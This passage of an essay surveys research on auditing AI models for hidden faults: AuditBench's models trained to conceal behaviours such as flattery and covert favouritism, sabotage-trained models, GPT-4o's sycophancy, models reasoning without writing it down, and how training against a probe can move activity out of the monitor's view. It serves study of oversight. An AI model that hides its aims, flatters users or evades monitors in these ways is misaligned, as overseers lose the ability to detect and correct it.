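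In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. All were then trained, either weakly or strongly, not to reveal it when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

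| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

With each of the three best tools, a second AI writes a wide variety of inputs and the agent reads the model's responses. None of these tools looks inside the network. Without the second AI, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

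Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Tools that use a network's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Often a tool produced a good clue, but the agent overlooked it among the noise or failed to turn it into the right guess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so a more capable one might get more out of the same clues.

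The rates also make every tool look better than it would in a real audit, because all 56 models had something to find. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. Someone auditing a real model would have ten guesses and no assurance that any was right.

### Faults that nobody planted

Narrow training may leave clearer traces in a network than ordinary training does, so faults planted this way could be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore used odd behaviour that models already showed.

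In one case, a model called Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
 return Math.floor(
 Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With the values 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. The names `max` and `min` caused the errors, since only one of 30 answers misstated the range after the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`.

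Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change the behaviour. Sometimes Claude had only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activity: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder that describes the activity in ordinary sentences, or an "activation oracle" that answers questions about it.

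None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and when another AI spent a night trying to improve how each tool was used. The tools affected individual answers, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the thing the researchers had changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Of the changes that affected the behaviour, only 0.6% had a natural language description that stated the cause.

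This result is a fairly serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer causes by reading a network's activity. It is not evidence against steering, or against attribution graphs that people test by intervention, because the rules allowed only reading. The researchers reasonably excluded interventions, since anyone free to change the prompt could run the experiment and see what happened. Changing the prompt was also the easiest way to explain Gemma's mistake, and it required no access to the network's insides.

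Companies use these tools on models they release. At Anthropic, according to Der and colleagues, researchers usually start from a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, identify the features that were active, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested, and then look for those features in other conversations. The company also tested its audits on models it had trained to sabotage it openly, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that the audits can catch them. Open sabotage is the easy case, however, and people mostly fear that a dangerous model would hide what it was doing.

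### What researchers expect

Amodei set the field's most prominent target in April 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might come first. By December 2026 the published results were well short of the target. Even on planted faults, the best tool in *AuditBench*, which wasn't an interpretability tool, missed 42%.

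In May 2025 Nanda gave up his earlier belief that interpretability was the only realistic way to be sure that a very capable AI was not deceiving people. That belief is attractive because such an AI could tell its developers whatever they wanted to hear but would find it harder to fake its internal activity. Nanda argued that people who held this view judged behavioural tests by a strict standard but did not apply it to interpretability, which has deep problems too. Its tools make errors of unknown size, and nobody can show that a search for deception has missed nothing. He recommended using interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. That December his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress.

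Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in an essay for AI Frontiers that calls the mechanistic programme misguided. They compare a network to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases where accidents happen. They also list discoveries that did not last. One method for highlighting the parts of a picture that mattered to a classifier gave almost the same results after researchers replaced some of the classifier's layers with random numbers. They would rather study patterns across many units at once and use them to steer models, without asking what each part does.

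The argument about compression is a good reason to doubt that we can explain everything about a network. It is a weaker reason to doubt that we can explain one thing about it, because a true statement about a very large object can be short. The program that doubles its last number before printing is an example.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers sceptics that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can examine them at will. Biologists, he adds, have not given up. He also names improvements to image classifiers and language models that came from studying how networks work. But he concedes that he still has no success story to offer on safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and corrected it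 through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of its internals played no part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for the time when such testing fails.

Hubinger's call for new auditing techniques suggests that time may be coming. Many developers rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Lindsey reported in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also reported that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

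Anthropic's interpretability team has accordingly moved away from its earlier main aim of fully explaining how networks work. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, especially catching misbehaviour that is not apparent from a model's words and finding out why incidents happened. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The sceptics have largely won the argument about complete explanations for now, but demand for partial ones has grown.

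### From an explanation to a constraint

Most of these methods identify particular causes by showing that a feature was active and that changing it changed the answer. This is useful for investigating an accident, but ruling out a behaviour requires knowing all of its causes. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, because it could recall the fact by more than one path. The neurons were readable, but switching off one of them would have achieved little. A tendency to deceive may well be at least as spread out as a fact.

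Finding a bad feature can be good evidence of a problem, but finding none is weak evidence of safety unless the audit rarely misses. If a feature for deception is active while a model reports its results, and suppressing it changes the report, developers have good reason to stop and investigate. They don't have that reason if the feature is active while the model summarises a novel about a swindler. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would detect such an aim 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. With a 99% detection rate, it would fall to about 0.1%. But developers can measure the detection rate only on faults they have planted, and they have to guess how well it applies to others.

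Defenders can reply that this is also true of behavioural tests. If tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an inspection of the internals misses half, the two together miss only 10%, provided their failures are independent. Nanda argues for an extra layer on this basis. Independence is more plausible here than it was for Knight and Leveson's students because the two methods use different evidence, though both depend on people thinking of what to look for.

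A probe can also monitor a network continuously. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, ten of which involve dangerous behaviour. A probe that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, about 1,000 of them false. No company could shut down its chatbot at each alarm, but it could run a slower, more careful check on the flagged conversations much more easily than on all million. This lowers the failure rate, which developers can measure for known kinds of misbehaviour without understanding the rest of the network.

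The monitor is useful only as long as nobody trains the network against it. If developers penalise a model whenever the probe raises an alarm, training may remove the dangerous behaviour or just move the activity to a direction the probe does not measure, and both outcomes get the same score. A supplier can make explanations mislead in a similar way. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, cite a model that based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, although a widely used explanation tool attributed them to something harmless like age.

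An explanation of a network constrains its behaviour more firmly when people don't have to rely on the parts it leaves out. Compact proofs achieve this by assuming the worst about the unexplained part, though so far only for tiny networks. OpenAI's circuit for quotation marks suggests a more drastic method, which is to delete the unexplained part. Someone who ran only the circuit would have a program of a few steps that they could check like any other, but it could only close quotations. No one has come close to explaining enough of a large model for the explained part to work as a useful assistant on its own.
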